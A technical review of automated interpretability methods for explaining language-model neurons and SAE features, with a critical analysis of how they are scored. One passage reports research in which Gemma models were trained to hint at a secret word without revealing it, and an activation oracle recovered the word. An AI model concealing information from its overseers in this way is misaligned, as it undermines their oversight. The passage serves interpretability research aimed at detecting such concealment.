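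For one feature, VocabProj led to the explanation "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". As the explanation predicted, a sentence about player agency and branching narratives activated the feature, and strengthening the feature made the model write about games.

Most of the revivals are weaker evidence. Gemini's sentences account for only 70 of the 576, while 423 came from prompts that contained only the beginning-of-sequence token and one other token. Any activation above zero counted as a revival, and each feature had 1,600 chances to activate. Without a control that used random tokens, it is hard to tell how many features were revived because of the explanations and how many would have responded to almost any unusual input.

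### When the two explanations disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj explanations of 100 Gemma Scope features by hand to find out how often the input and output sides differ.

| Relation | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both explanations name the same thing |
| Composition | 23% | Each describes a different aspect, and they make sense together |
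| Abstraction | 23% | The output explanation is a broader version of the input explanation |
| Different | 13% | The two have no clear relation |

All 100 features had explanations that passed both tests. An explanation is less likely to pass both when a feature's input and output have little in common, so the real share of disagreements is probably higher than in this sample.

For a feature in layer 19, for example, the explanation based on exemplars was "references to political events and milestones", while the tokens the feature promoted were about days, weeks and weekends. Either explanation alone would omit what activates the feature or what it promotes.

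A single explanation of such a feature should therefore have two parts, one for what activates it and one for what it makes more likely. The prompt for the combined explanations specifies this format and includes a worked example of a neuron that finds verbs ending in "-ing" and then promotes words for direction or movement. Under the prompt, GPT-4o-mini can link the two parts if they are related and should otherwise just state both. This matters for the 13% of features with no clear relation, where GPT-4o-mini could easily invent one to write a fluent sentence. When the two parts are similar, one phrase is enough to cover both.

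A feature that tracks a word's position in a passage may not promote any particular words, so the token lists from VocabProj and TokenChange are unlikely to describe it well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the results depend on how they worded the explainer model's prompt.

Neuronpedia now has explanations from *np_acts-logits-general*, a method whose name suggests that it uses both activations and output logits. For one feature of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the older method produced "instances of the word 'ultimate'" and the newer one produced "ultimate followed by a noun". The newer explanation also describes what comes next, but it doesn't separate the cause of the activation from its effect. This problem was still under discussion in May 2026, when *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) distinguished a label for when a feature is active from a label for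 the effect of changing it.

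## PRISM and several explanations per feature

A two-part explanation can cover a feature whose input and effect differ, but it still assumes that only one kind of text activates the feature. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (preprint June 2025, NeurIPS 2025) gives every feature five explanations. For example, an earlier list had marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic" (it might have only one meaning), but PRISM's five explanations of it have little in common.

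### From a thousand excerpts to five explanations

PRISM runs 512-token excerpts of web text through the target model and averages each feature's activation over each excerpt's tokens. It then divides the top 1% of these averages into 1,000 equal steps and takes one excerpt from each. These 1,000 excerpts are more likely to cover different subjects than OpenAI's five top excerpts, which can easily all be about the same one.

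Next, an embedding model turned each excerpt into a vector, and an algorithm called k-means sorted the vectors into five clusters. K-means starts with five centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

For each cluster, Gemini 1.5 Pro received the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation and wrote one explanation. Brackets marked the tokens whose activation was in the top 10% for their excerpt.

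The vectors represent whole excerpts, not the tokens on which the feature is active, so the clusters can group excerpts by subject rather than by what activates the feature. For one Gemma Scope feature, all five explanations mention time and differ only in context. A cluster can also mix unrelated excerpts. One explanation of a GPT-2 XL neuron includes the health benefits of avocado, teriyaki chicken wings and reptile parasites. The top 10% of a 512-token excerpt is about 51 tokens, so for a neuron, Gemini may have had to find a pattern in about 1,000 marked tokens.

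K-means also returns five clusters whether a feature has one meaning or twenty. The PRISM paper acknowledges that five explanations may miss some of a feature's main concepts. *SPICE*, by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, later criticised the fixed number of clusters in such methods as a manual rule of thumb that limits their use.

### Scoring with generated text

PRISM scores its explanations with a method adapted from *CoSy* (2024), which Kopf, Bommer and colleagues introduced for image models. In *CoSy*, a text-to-image model generates pictures that fit an explanation. The neuron's activations on these pictures form the set $A_1$, and its activations on ordinary photographs form the control set $A_0$.

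For language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes ten texts that include the concept described in the explanation. The control set is 1,000 random entries from Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts. Each text's activation is again the average over its tokens.

The main score is the AUC, the same statistic as EleutherAI's AUROC. Here it is the share of pairs in which the generated text has the higher activation:

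$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a<b]}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}$$

The second score is the mean activation difference (MAD), which divides the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation of the control activations:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{\sigma_{A_0}}$$

Suppose a neuron's average activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on four control texts, and 0.35 and 0.5 on two generated ones. The first generated text has a higher average than three of the controls and the second has a higher average than all four, so the AUC is 7/8, or about 0.88. The generated texts average 0.425 and the controls average 0.25. The standard deviation of the controls is about 0.13, so the MAD is about 1.4. MAD is almost the same as SASC's score, but its control texts are random, while SASC's were written not to fit the explanation.

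Kopf and colleagues tested the image version of CoSy on output neurons of image classifiers, where the correct label for each neuron is known. Correct labels had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had averages between 0.44 and 0.49. The PRISM study has no comparable test on language-model features with known answers. *LINE* (2026) still uses CoSy for image models.

CoSy measures an explanation's precision but not its recall. If a neuron responds to both academic citations and Korean text, an explanation that mentions only Korean can get a perfect AUC. PRISM is designed to cover the other meanings too, but its benchmark doesn't measure whether it does. A direct test would count how many of the texts that activate a feature fit at least one of its five explanations.

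### The benchmark

The researchers tested 60 features from each of three targets and 59 from GPT-2 small, split across an early, a middle and a late layer. Writing the five explanations took about nine minutes per feature on one GPU, and generating the test texts took another three minutes. At nine minutes each, explaining all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take more than five years on one GPU, although some of the computation could be shared between neurons.

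The preprint compares PRISM with GPT-Explain and the output-centric explanations. The final version adds explanations from Transluce and Neuronpedia, and a MaxAct baseline, which uses PRISM's prompt with a feature's top five exemplars. The table gives the average AUC and, in brackets, the share of explanations with a positive MAD. For the best of five, the figure in brackets is the share of features.

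| Explanations | GPT-2 XL, neurons | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | GPT-2 small, SAE features | Gemma Scope, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | – | 0.54 (50%) | 0.53 (12%) | 0.60 (50%) |
| GPT-Explain | 0.64 (65%) | – | – | – |
| Transluce | – | 0.59 (63%) | – | – |
| Neuronpedia | – | – | 0.54 (19%) | 0.62 (63%) |
| Output-centric | – | 0.55 (58%) | 0.57 (22%) | 0.58 (47%) |
| PRISM, mean of five | 0.65 (66%) | 0.52 (51%) | 0.51 (13%) | 0.43 (25%) |
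| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 (92%) | 0.71 (82%) | 0.57 (29%) | 0.54 (38%) |

The table leaves out the published MaxAct result for GPT-2 XL because it is probably a copying error. It is identical to the GPT-2 small result, including a share of 11.86%, or 7 of 59 features. That share fits GPT-2 small but is impossible with GPT-2 XL's 60 features.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* claims that the best of PRISM's five explanations scores highest for every combination of model and feature type, but then names Gemma Scope as an exception where Neuronpedia is slightly better. All three other methods beat PRISM's best explanation on Gemma Scope, and on GPT-2 small its AUC only ties with that of the output-centric method. The confidence intervals overlap in these cases, so PRISM may not be worse.

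However, the average PRISM explanation on Gemma Scope is clearly worse than the MaxAct one, with 95% intervals of 0.39 to 0.46 for PRISM and 0.50 to 0.69 for MaxAct. The exemplars may not account for the whole difference, because the explanations also came from different models. PRISM used Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google had withdrawn it by the time the MaxAct explanations were generated, so those came from Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

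The preprint suggested that the output-centric explanations did well on Gemma Scope because they take the feature's effect on the output into account. The final version repeats this suggestion, but it no longer fits the results, because Neuronpedia's explanations now score highest on Gemma Scope and MaxAct, which uses only activating text, also beats the output-centric method.

### The best of five

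The conference slides for *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* report that PRISM's best explanations score 0.85 on GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.64 for GPT-Explain, OpenAI's method from 2023. But PRISM had five attempts per neuron and GPT-Explain had one. PRISM's five explanations average 0.65, about the same as GPT-Explain's score.

Taking the best of five raises the score even if the explanations are useless. Suppose the generated texts activate a neuron no more than the control texts do, so that the expected AUC is 0.5. With ten generated texts and 1,000 controls, chance alone gives the AUC a standard deviation of

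$$\sqrt{\frac{10+1000+1}{12\times 10\times 1000}} \approx 0.09$$

The best of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which here gives an AUC of about 0.61. When the researchers randomly reassigned the explanations to other features as a control, the best of five reached 0.65. The extra 0.04 may arise because ten texts on one subject tend to activate a neuron to a similar degree, so the AUC varies more than it would with independent texts.

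The 0.85 score should therefore be compared with a baseline of 0.65, not 0.5. PRISM's best explanations still score well above that baseline, which is good evidence that at least one of the five often captures something real about a neuron. But 0.85 and 0.64 are not directly comparable, so the difference between them is weak evidence of which method writes better explanations.

The same effect appeared in another control, where the researchers wrote explanations from the quarter of excerpts on which the GPT-2 XL neurons were least active. The best of five explanations still scored 0.69, while the mean was 0.53.

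On GPT-2 XL, 92% of neurons have a positive MAD for at least one of PRISM's five explanations, but this is not by itself evidence that the explanations are good. If each explanation independently had an even chance of a positive MAD, the share would be 97%.

Using more clusters also raised the best score and lowered the mean. The PRISM paper suggests that more clusters isolate finer patterns but split coherent ones. This may be true, but part of the rise in the best score would be expected just from having more explanations to choose from. If scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the expected best of ten would be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for the best of five.

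Choosing the best explanation by its score is a reasonable way to use PRISM, as it was for Transluce, but the PRISM benchmark reports that score on the same ten texts it used to make the choice. Transluce checked a sample of its choices on new text.

PRISM probably also had an advantage in how the exemplars were chosen. It selected them by their average activation over 512 tokens, and the test used the same kind of average. OpenAI selected 64-token excerpts by their activations on single tokens. Even so, PRISM's average explanation of a GPT-2 XL neuron only matches GPT-Explain's. On Llama it scores 0.52, below Transluce's 0.59, although the intervals overlap slightly.

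The choice of language model seems to matter less. Qwen3 32B wrote explanations about as good as Gemini's. Using other models to write the test texts lowered the scores slightly but didn't change the methods' ranking.

### How polysemantic a feature is

PRISM's second measure, the polysemanticity score, compares a feature's five explanations with one another. An embedding model $e$ turns each explanation $s_i$ into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity of the ten pairs:

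$$P = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(e(s_i),\,e(s_j)\big)$$

Despite its name, a low score means that a feature is polysemantic, because its explanations differ. A high score means that they agree.

Seven people labelled the clusters of eight features and rated how consistent their labels were on a scale from 0 to 1. For a polysemantic neuron in GPT-2 XL, their rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. The researchers report strong agreement overall. But the participants worked with PRISM's clusters, so their ratings can't show whether the clusters match what the feature responds to.

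The score also depends on the quality of the explanations. For Llama's neurons, it was often close to the score for randomly assigned explanations, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that these neurons respond to diverse concepts. But Llama's explanations have an average AUC of only 0.52, so they may differ because most of them are wrong. Gemma Scope's features had the most similar explanations but the lowest average AUC, so a feature's five explanations can be similar and still all be wrong.

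### Neurons against SAE features

PRISM's best explanations have AUCs of 0.85 and 0.71 for the two sets of neurons, and 0.57 and 0.54 for the two sets of SAE features. The researchers conclude that neurons can be explained more reliably than SAE features, which they say adds to doubts about whether SAEs improve interpretability. Bricken et al. and Paulo et al. had found the opposite when they compared neurons and SAE features from the same model.

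The PRISM benchmark uses neurons from GPT-2 XL and Llama but SAE features from GPT-2 small and Gemma, so it doesn't compare the two feature types within the same model.

The result also depends on the statistic. In the preprint, SAE features had a higher average MAD for their best explanations than neurons did, at 6.0 and 5.3 against 3.0 and 1.2. These averages are unreliable, because the standard deviation for GPT-2 small was 41. An SAE feature that is inactive on nearly all the control texts has a very small $\sigma_{A_0}$, so a single active text can produce a very large MAD. The final version reports only the share of positive MADs, which avoids this problem but leaves out the one result on which SAE features were ahead.

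The share of positive MADs has a different bias, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test also has. A wrong explanation of a neuron should have a positive MAD about half the time, but an SAE feature that is inactive on all ten generated texts cannot have one. On GPT-2 small, only 17 of 59 features had a positive MAD even with the best of five explanations, and many of the others were probably inactive on the generated texts.

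On Gemma Scope, the average AUC of 0.43 is significantly below chance. Wrong explanations alone should give an AUC of about 0.5, so the features were probably more active on the control texts for some unrelated reason, such as a difference in length or style. If so, 0.5 is the wrong baseline for these features.

Averaging over tokens may also penalise features that are active on few tokens. Suppose an SAE feature has an activation of 10 on one token in a 512-token text that fits its explanation, and an activation of 0.1 on 100 tokens of a control text of the same length. Both averages are about 0.02, so the test scores the two texts the same, although the strongest activation in the first is 100 times higher. Averaging suits pictures better, because an object can fill the frame. Kopf and colleagues found that prompts for close-ups worked well for models trained on objects. PRISM's prompt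 for test texts only requires each one to include the concept, so a single mention is enough.

This is an inference from how the test works, since the PRISM study does not try another way of combining the activations. Scoring the same texts by their highest activation instead of their average would show how much of the gap comes from averaging. Averaging is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the highest activation and many of their explanations of SAE features still failed the input test.

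## Explainers that read activations or run experiments

In all the systems described so far, the explainer model works from evidence that researchers have collected for it, such as text excerpts or lists of tokens. Some newer explainers instead receive the feature's direction vector as input. Others are language model agents that choose and run their own experiments on the feature.

### Asking a model about its own feature

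Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, used Google's Gemma 2B to explain its own SAE features. They gave it the prompt "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and, in an early layer, replaced the residual stream at "X" with $s\,d_i$, the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ multiplied by a scale $s$. Gemma then completed the sentence "The meaning of the word 'X' is". This method, which they call self-explanation, needs no exemplars and no larger model. It comes from SelfIE and Patchscopes, two earlier methods for explaining ordinary activations.

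Gemma gives contradictory answers when the scale $s$ is too small and generic ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific", when it is too large. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore generated 32 explanations at scales from 0 to 200 and ranked them by two measurements.

The first is self-similarity, the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, in layer 16. A high value suggests that information about the feature has reached the point where the answer begins. But self-similarity keeps rising after the answers have become generic. The second measurement is entropy, which is high when the model is unsure of the first token of its answer. Entropy often has a local minimum near the best scale and rises again as the answers become generic. After normalising both, the researchers combined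 them:

$$C(s) = \alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(s) - (1-\alpha)\,H(s)$$

Suppose the explanations at scales of 10, 40 and 150 have similarities of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 and entropies of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, their combined scores are −0.05, 0.25 and 0.05, so the explanation at scale 40 ranks first.

Llama 70B rated one of the three top-ranked explanations as agreeing with Neuronpedia's for about 54% of the features tested. Kharlapenko and colleagues then checked 100 disagreements by hand. With lenient marking, only self-explanation was right for 33 features and only Neuronpedia was right for 9. With strict marking, the figures were 20 and 21. Much of the difference comes from features like the one for "compile", where Neuronpedia's explanation named the word and Gemma's described its meaning.

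The tie under strict marking is a modest result because Neuronpedia's explanations came from GPT-3.5, which was given only a few top exemplars, and because the researchers had already removed the features with low self-similarity. They say the comparison is not fully fair.

Self-explanation works particularly poorly for features that respond to spelling. For a feature that is active on words beginning with "Char", Gemma wrote definitions that fit "charity" and "charming" but never mentioned the letters. A second prompt, which asks the model to repeat "X" four times, sometimes recovers the token.

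The main safeguard against a wrong explanation is self-similarity, since a low peak often marks a feature that Gemma cannot explain. But it is unreliable, as both prompts failed on one feature, which the researchers label "Sara"/"trace", despite its high self-similarity. The second prompt's failures are generally easier to spot, because Gemma then mostly produces a blank or the word "repeat". Neither check tests an explanation on text, so a fluent but wrong definition can go unnoticed unless someone scores it separately.

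### Training a model to read features

Fine-tuning the explainer can replace the search for a scale. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers at Transluce and MIT inserted SAE features from Llama Scope into a prompt as if each were a token, and trained several explainer models to produce Neuronpedia's explanation of each feature. The target model in the main experiment was Llama 3.1 8B. When the explainer was Qwen3 8B or Llama 3.1 70B, training also fitted a linear map from the target's vectors to the explainer's.

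The test used 1,550 features that were not in the training data. GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each new explanation matched Neuronpedia's, and a trained simulator produced simulation scores. The researchers also tested the explainers on whole residual-stream vectors, which were not in the training data either. All figures below are out of 100.

| Explainer | Match with Neuronpedia | Simulation score, SAE features | Simulation score, whole vectors |
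|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76 | 45 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77 | 43 | 47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70 | 41 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random initial map | 64 | 40 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained map | 74 | 45 | 34 |
| Explanation of the most similar training feature | 59 | 34 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five scales | 40 | 36 | 43 |
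| Neuronpedia's explanations | 100 | 43 | – |

The trained explainer does more than copy the explanation of a similar feature. Its simulation score is slightly higher than that of the explanations it learned from, partly because of errors in Neuronpedia's explanations. The researchers examined 100 cases in which GPT-4.1-mini had found no match between the two explanations, and attributed only 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer. In about 44%, Neuronpedia's explanation was vague or wrong. For a feature that responds to phrases like "rather than", Neuronpedia's explanation was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

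Simulation on real text protects against wrong explanations better than self-similarity does. But the simulator also learned from Neuronpedia's explanations, so it may favour their style. The same concern applies to Transluce's earlier simulator.

The explainer needs no exemplars once trained, and training takes fairly few examples. When trained on 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the full training set), Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final match with Neuronpedia and 80% of its final simulation score. Qwen3 8B reached 35% and 24%.

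### Whether a model explains itself best

The researchers conclude that fine-tuned versions of a model explain its features better than other models do, an advantage they call privileged access. For SAE features, the results support a narrower claim, because Llama 3 8B, the target's predecessor, explained the target's features as well as the target did. Its activations have an average similarity of 97% to the target's, compared with 0.1% for Qwen3 8B. The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to the target's.

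The results for Llama 3.1 70B support this reading. First training its linear map to align the two models' activations raised its match with Neuronpedia from 64 to 74 and brought its simulation score on SAE features level with the target's. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from misaligned activations. Gemma 2 9B reached a 43% match when explaining its own features, while its instruction-tuned version reached 57% and Llama 3.1 8B only 34% on the same features.

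A second design separates self-explanation from general ability. Each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, learned to predict the results of experiments on itself and on the other. In the first task, the experimenters replaced an activation with one from another prompt, and the explainer predicted the effect on the answer. In the second, the explainer predicted how removing a hint would affect the answer to a multiple-choice question. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

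| Target | Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 64 | 83 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 42 | 57 |

Each model did better on itself, so neither was simply the better explainer. But this advantage may not come from reading activations. A model can predict its answer without the hint by working out how it would answer the question. In the first task, explainers trained without the replacement activation kept most of the advantage. Qwen3 8B still got 60% right about itself and Llama 3.1 8B got 45%, both higher than the other model scored with the activation. This may be because the explainer can work out what a copy of itself would do.

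### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers to answer free-form questions about activations, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of its target model, which was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B Instruct, Qwen3 8B or Claude Haiku 3.5. For the three open models, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the vector $h$ at a placeholder token:

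$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The added vector always has the same length as $h$, so there is no scale to choose. The roughly one million training examples include questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and a task in which the oracle predicts the tokens before or after an activation.

An oracle can answer correctly for the wrong reason. Activations contain a lot of information about the input text, so an oracle might reconstruct the text and answer from that. Researchers call this text inversion. They could then learn the same thing by reading the text themselves.

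To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned target models on invented biographies of 100 people. They gave a target only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food. The answer is not in the text, and the oracle had never been trained on the fine-tuned model. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. In another test, Gemma models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

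These results are good evidence that oracles can read more than the input text. But the oracles were wrong much more often than right on both tests, so the results give little reason to trust any single answer. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

For SAE features, explaining from the vector worked no better than explaining from exemplars. In a preliminary experiment on Qwen3 8B, Karvonen and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to explain about 60,000 features, then trained an oracle on about 45,000 explanations with detection scores above 80%. The oracle became much better at explaining features but did not surpass GPT-5 mini. Replacing GPT-5 mini would also have saved little money, since its explanations cost about $1,000 in total, or less than two cents per feature. The trained explainer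 for Llama 3.1 8B beat its baseline, but the baseline explanations came from Neuronpedia and were often faulty.

Text inversion is still one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). The paper proposes improvements including better training conversations, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injected signal. It predicts larger gains from a better self-supervised training task.

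### Agents that test their explanations

An explainer that only reads exemplars or vectors cannot check its guess. In 2023, OpenAI's revision step let GPT-4 propose counterexamples and read the resulting activations. Agents extend this to repeated rounds of experiments. Shaham and colleagues introduced an early example, MAIA, in 2024 for computer vision models. MAIA is a vision-language model with tools for finding exemplars and generating test images, and it uses the results of each experiment to plan the next.

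*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains SAE features with an agent that uses GPT-5 in every role. GPT-5 starts with a feature's top ten exemplars from Neuronpedia and writes four hypotheses, at least one about text that should not activate the feature. It then writes a short test text for each hypothesis, and the target model processes it. Depending on the feature's activation, GPT-5 accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, rewords it, or keeps it and tries another test. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses, so the explanation of a polysemantic feature can include several meanings.

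For one feature of Qwen3 4B, an explanation written in one pass was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". The top-activating examples alone could not have ruled out the broader explanation.

Han and colleagues tested ten features from each of four layers in three target models. GPT-5 also wrote the one-pass explanations, using Neuronpedia's method. These are averages over the four layers:

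| Target model | Generative accuracy, one pass | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Simulation score, one pass | Simulation score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy measures how often sentences written to fit an explanation activate the feature to at least half its highest exemplar activation. SAGE roughly doubled it, but the measure favours SAGE because refinement uses almost the same test, keeping a hypothesis if text written to fit it activates the feature. Generative accuracy also doesn't penalise an explanation for being too narrow. "The word *can't* in questions" could get a perfect score even if the feature responds to "can't" everywhere. The simulation score, which uses held-out exemplars, is safer evidence. It rose by only 0.07 on average and did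 not rise in layer 11 of Qwen3 4B.

SAGE uses many tokens to achieve this gain. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured about 796,000 tokens per feature, some 340 times the length of OpenAI's original prompt for one neuron. SAGE's explanations can also be hard to read. One begins "m-final subword detector (case-/domain-agnostic) with vowel+m hierarchy".

### Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent

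Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools designed to correct the faults they had found in explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's library. The target was a layer-20 SAE from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B. The agent could:

- retrieve exemplars from all levels of activation, and similar texts that do not activate the feature
- write texts that should or should not activate the feature, pairs that differ in one element, and texts meant to disprove its own hypothesis
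- list the tokens that the feature promotes, and steer the model with it
- save notes, and score a draft explanation.

These tools clearly helped on some features. Delphi explained one feature as the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns about television. But over the 27 features that Parkhamchuk and Payne scored with all three methods, the agent was no better than Delphi, which used the same model in one pass. The table also includes human explanations of the same features.

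| Explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the quality of the SAE features limits the scores. But such a limit would not explain why the human explanations scored so far below it. They trail by 18 to 27 points on detection and fuzzing, which require the scorer, Claude Haiku, to apply an explanation. The gap is within two points on embedding, which only compares the meaning of the explanation with that of the text. Embedding scores may miss real differences in precision, but the pattern is further evidence that Claude Haiku has trouble applying qualified explanations.

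Being able to score drafts also changed how the agent worked. On one feature it tested four theories, then rephrased its explanation 45 times for a possible gain of 2%, without running any more experiments. In several runs it reached a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. About 15% of the features seemed to be mainly about the output, but the agent rarely used steering, because describing a feature's effect does not raise the explanation's detection or fuzzing score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi.

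The agent therefore had good safeguards against wrong explanations but little reason to use them. Explaining each feature cost $0.39 to $1.70, so explaining all 16,384 features of this SAE would cost about $6,400 to $28,000. Transluce's system cost about $0.05 per neuron, including all 50 candidate explanations.

### Testing the limits of an explanation

Liu and colleagues' agent, DAFI, writes separate explanations of what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are connected. To test the first, a language model writes one set of prompts that should activate the feature and a set of boundary prompts, which are close in meaning but fall outside the explanation. If $A$ is the share of the first set that activates the feature and $B$ the share of boundary prompts that do not, the input score is

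$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

For the "can't" feature, suppose that only two of ten prompts written for the explanation "negative contractions" contain "can't", and no boundary prompt activates the feature. Then $A$ = 0.2, $B$ = 1 and the score is 0.33. For the explanation "*can't* in questions", all ten prompts activate the feature, but five of the ten boundary prompts might also activate it because they use "can't" in statements. Then $A$ = 1, $B$ = 0.5 and the score is 0.67. An explanation that is too broad lowers $A$, and one that is too narrow lowers $B$. Neither set of prompts is likely to reveal a second, unrelated meaning of the feature, because the boundary prompts stay close to the first meaning.

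With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DAFI scored 91.4% on 100 Gemma Scope features, against 78.3% for SAGE. It used 758,000 tokens per feature, slightly fewer than SAGE. DAFI revises its explanations against the same score, which gives it an advantage over SAGE. Comparing DAFI's scores before and after revision is more informative. Its first explanations, written from Neuronpedia's exemplars, scored 82.1%, already above SAGE's final result, and up to ten rounds of revision added 9.3 points.

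DAFI can also work without exemplars from a large body of text. It instead inserts every token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and records which tokens activate the feature. Explanations based on this evidence scored 72.7% at first and 88.5% after revision, so experiments helped more when the initial evidence was poorer. Claude Code, a general coding agent, reached 94.0% on a smaller set of 25 features, but used 13.3 million tokens per feature.

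The output and connection explanations depend more on a language model's judgment than the input explanation does. Evidence for the input explanation comes from the target model's activations, though a language model still chooses which texts to try. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat DeepSeek's ratings, and the two models agreed on 87% of pass-or-fail decisions about the output and 80% about the connection. Two researchers who rated 40 of the connections without seeing the scores also mostly agreed with DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78. These checks make it less likely that DeepSeek merely favours its own wording.

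## Whether scores from different methods can be compared

Published explanation scores use different scales. A simulation score of 0.8 is a correlation, for which guessing would score about 0, while a detection score of 0.8 is a share of correct answers, for which guessing would score 0.5. On Templeton and colleagues' specificity scale of 0 to 3, an average of 0.8 would be poor.

The name of a score can also be misleading. Feldhus and Kopf list *Llama Scope* among eleven studies that use simulator correlation, but in *Llama Scope*, GPT-4o rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Even two scores of the same kind can differ because the tests use different texts.

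### How rare the feature is

Suppose a scorer, given an explanation of a feature, accepts 80% of the texts that activate the feature and wrongly accepts 10% of the texts that don't. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 85% of the time.

If only one text in 1,000 activates the feature, a million texts include 1,000 that activate it. The scorer accepts 800 of these and 99,900 of the other 999,000. Only 800 of the 100,700 texts it accepts, or 0.8%, activate the feature.

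| Measure | Balanced test | One text in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.008 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.07 |

The explanation and the scorer are the same in both columns. Accuracy even rises, although a scorer that rejected every text would reach 0.999.

A balanced score can also hide a large difference between two explanations. If a second explanation leads the scorer to accept 70% of the activating texts but only 0.1% of the others, its balanced accuracy is also 85%. But in the set of a million texts, 41% of those the scorer accepts would activate the feature. EleutherAI's test has 100 inactive excerpts per feature, far too few to measure an error rate of 0.1%.

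Balanced tests help compare features that are active at different rates, because their results do not depend on how rare a feature is. But they don't show how often a feature's explanation will be wrong on ordinary text.

### Sanity checks for the measures

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures for scoring explanations on neurons from image and language models. They started with correct labels showing which inputs contain a neuron's concept. They then removed a random half of the positive labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, and separately doubled the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs to imitate one that is too broad. A measure passed if both changes lowered the score for more than 90% of neurons.

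Only five measures passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (the inputs that both contain the concept and activate the neuron, as a share of those that do either). The table shows some of the results, each with a method that uses the same or a similar measure. The last column comes from a separate test on neurons with known concepts, where 1 means every correct explanation scored higher than every incorrect one.

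| Measure | Similar score in | Score fell, half the labels removed | Score fell, labels doubled | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random sample | – | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top and random | GPT-Explain | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation, top and random | Bricken and colleagues | 80% | 60% | 0.34 |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC of the activations | PRISM | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
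| Mean activation difference | SASC | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Recall | Specificity ratings | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| F1 | Huang and colleagues | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |

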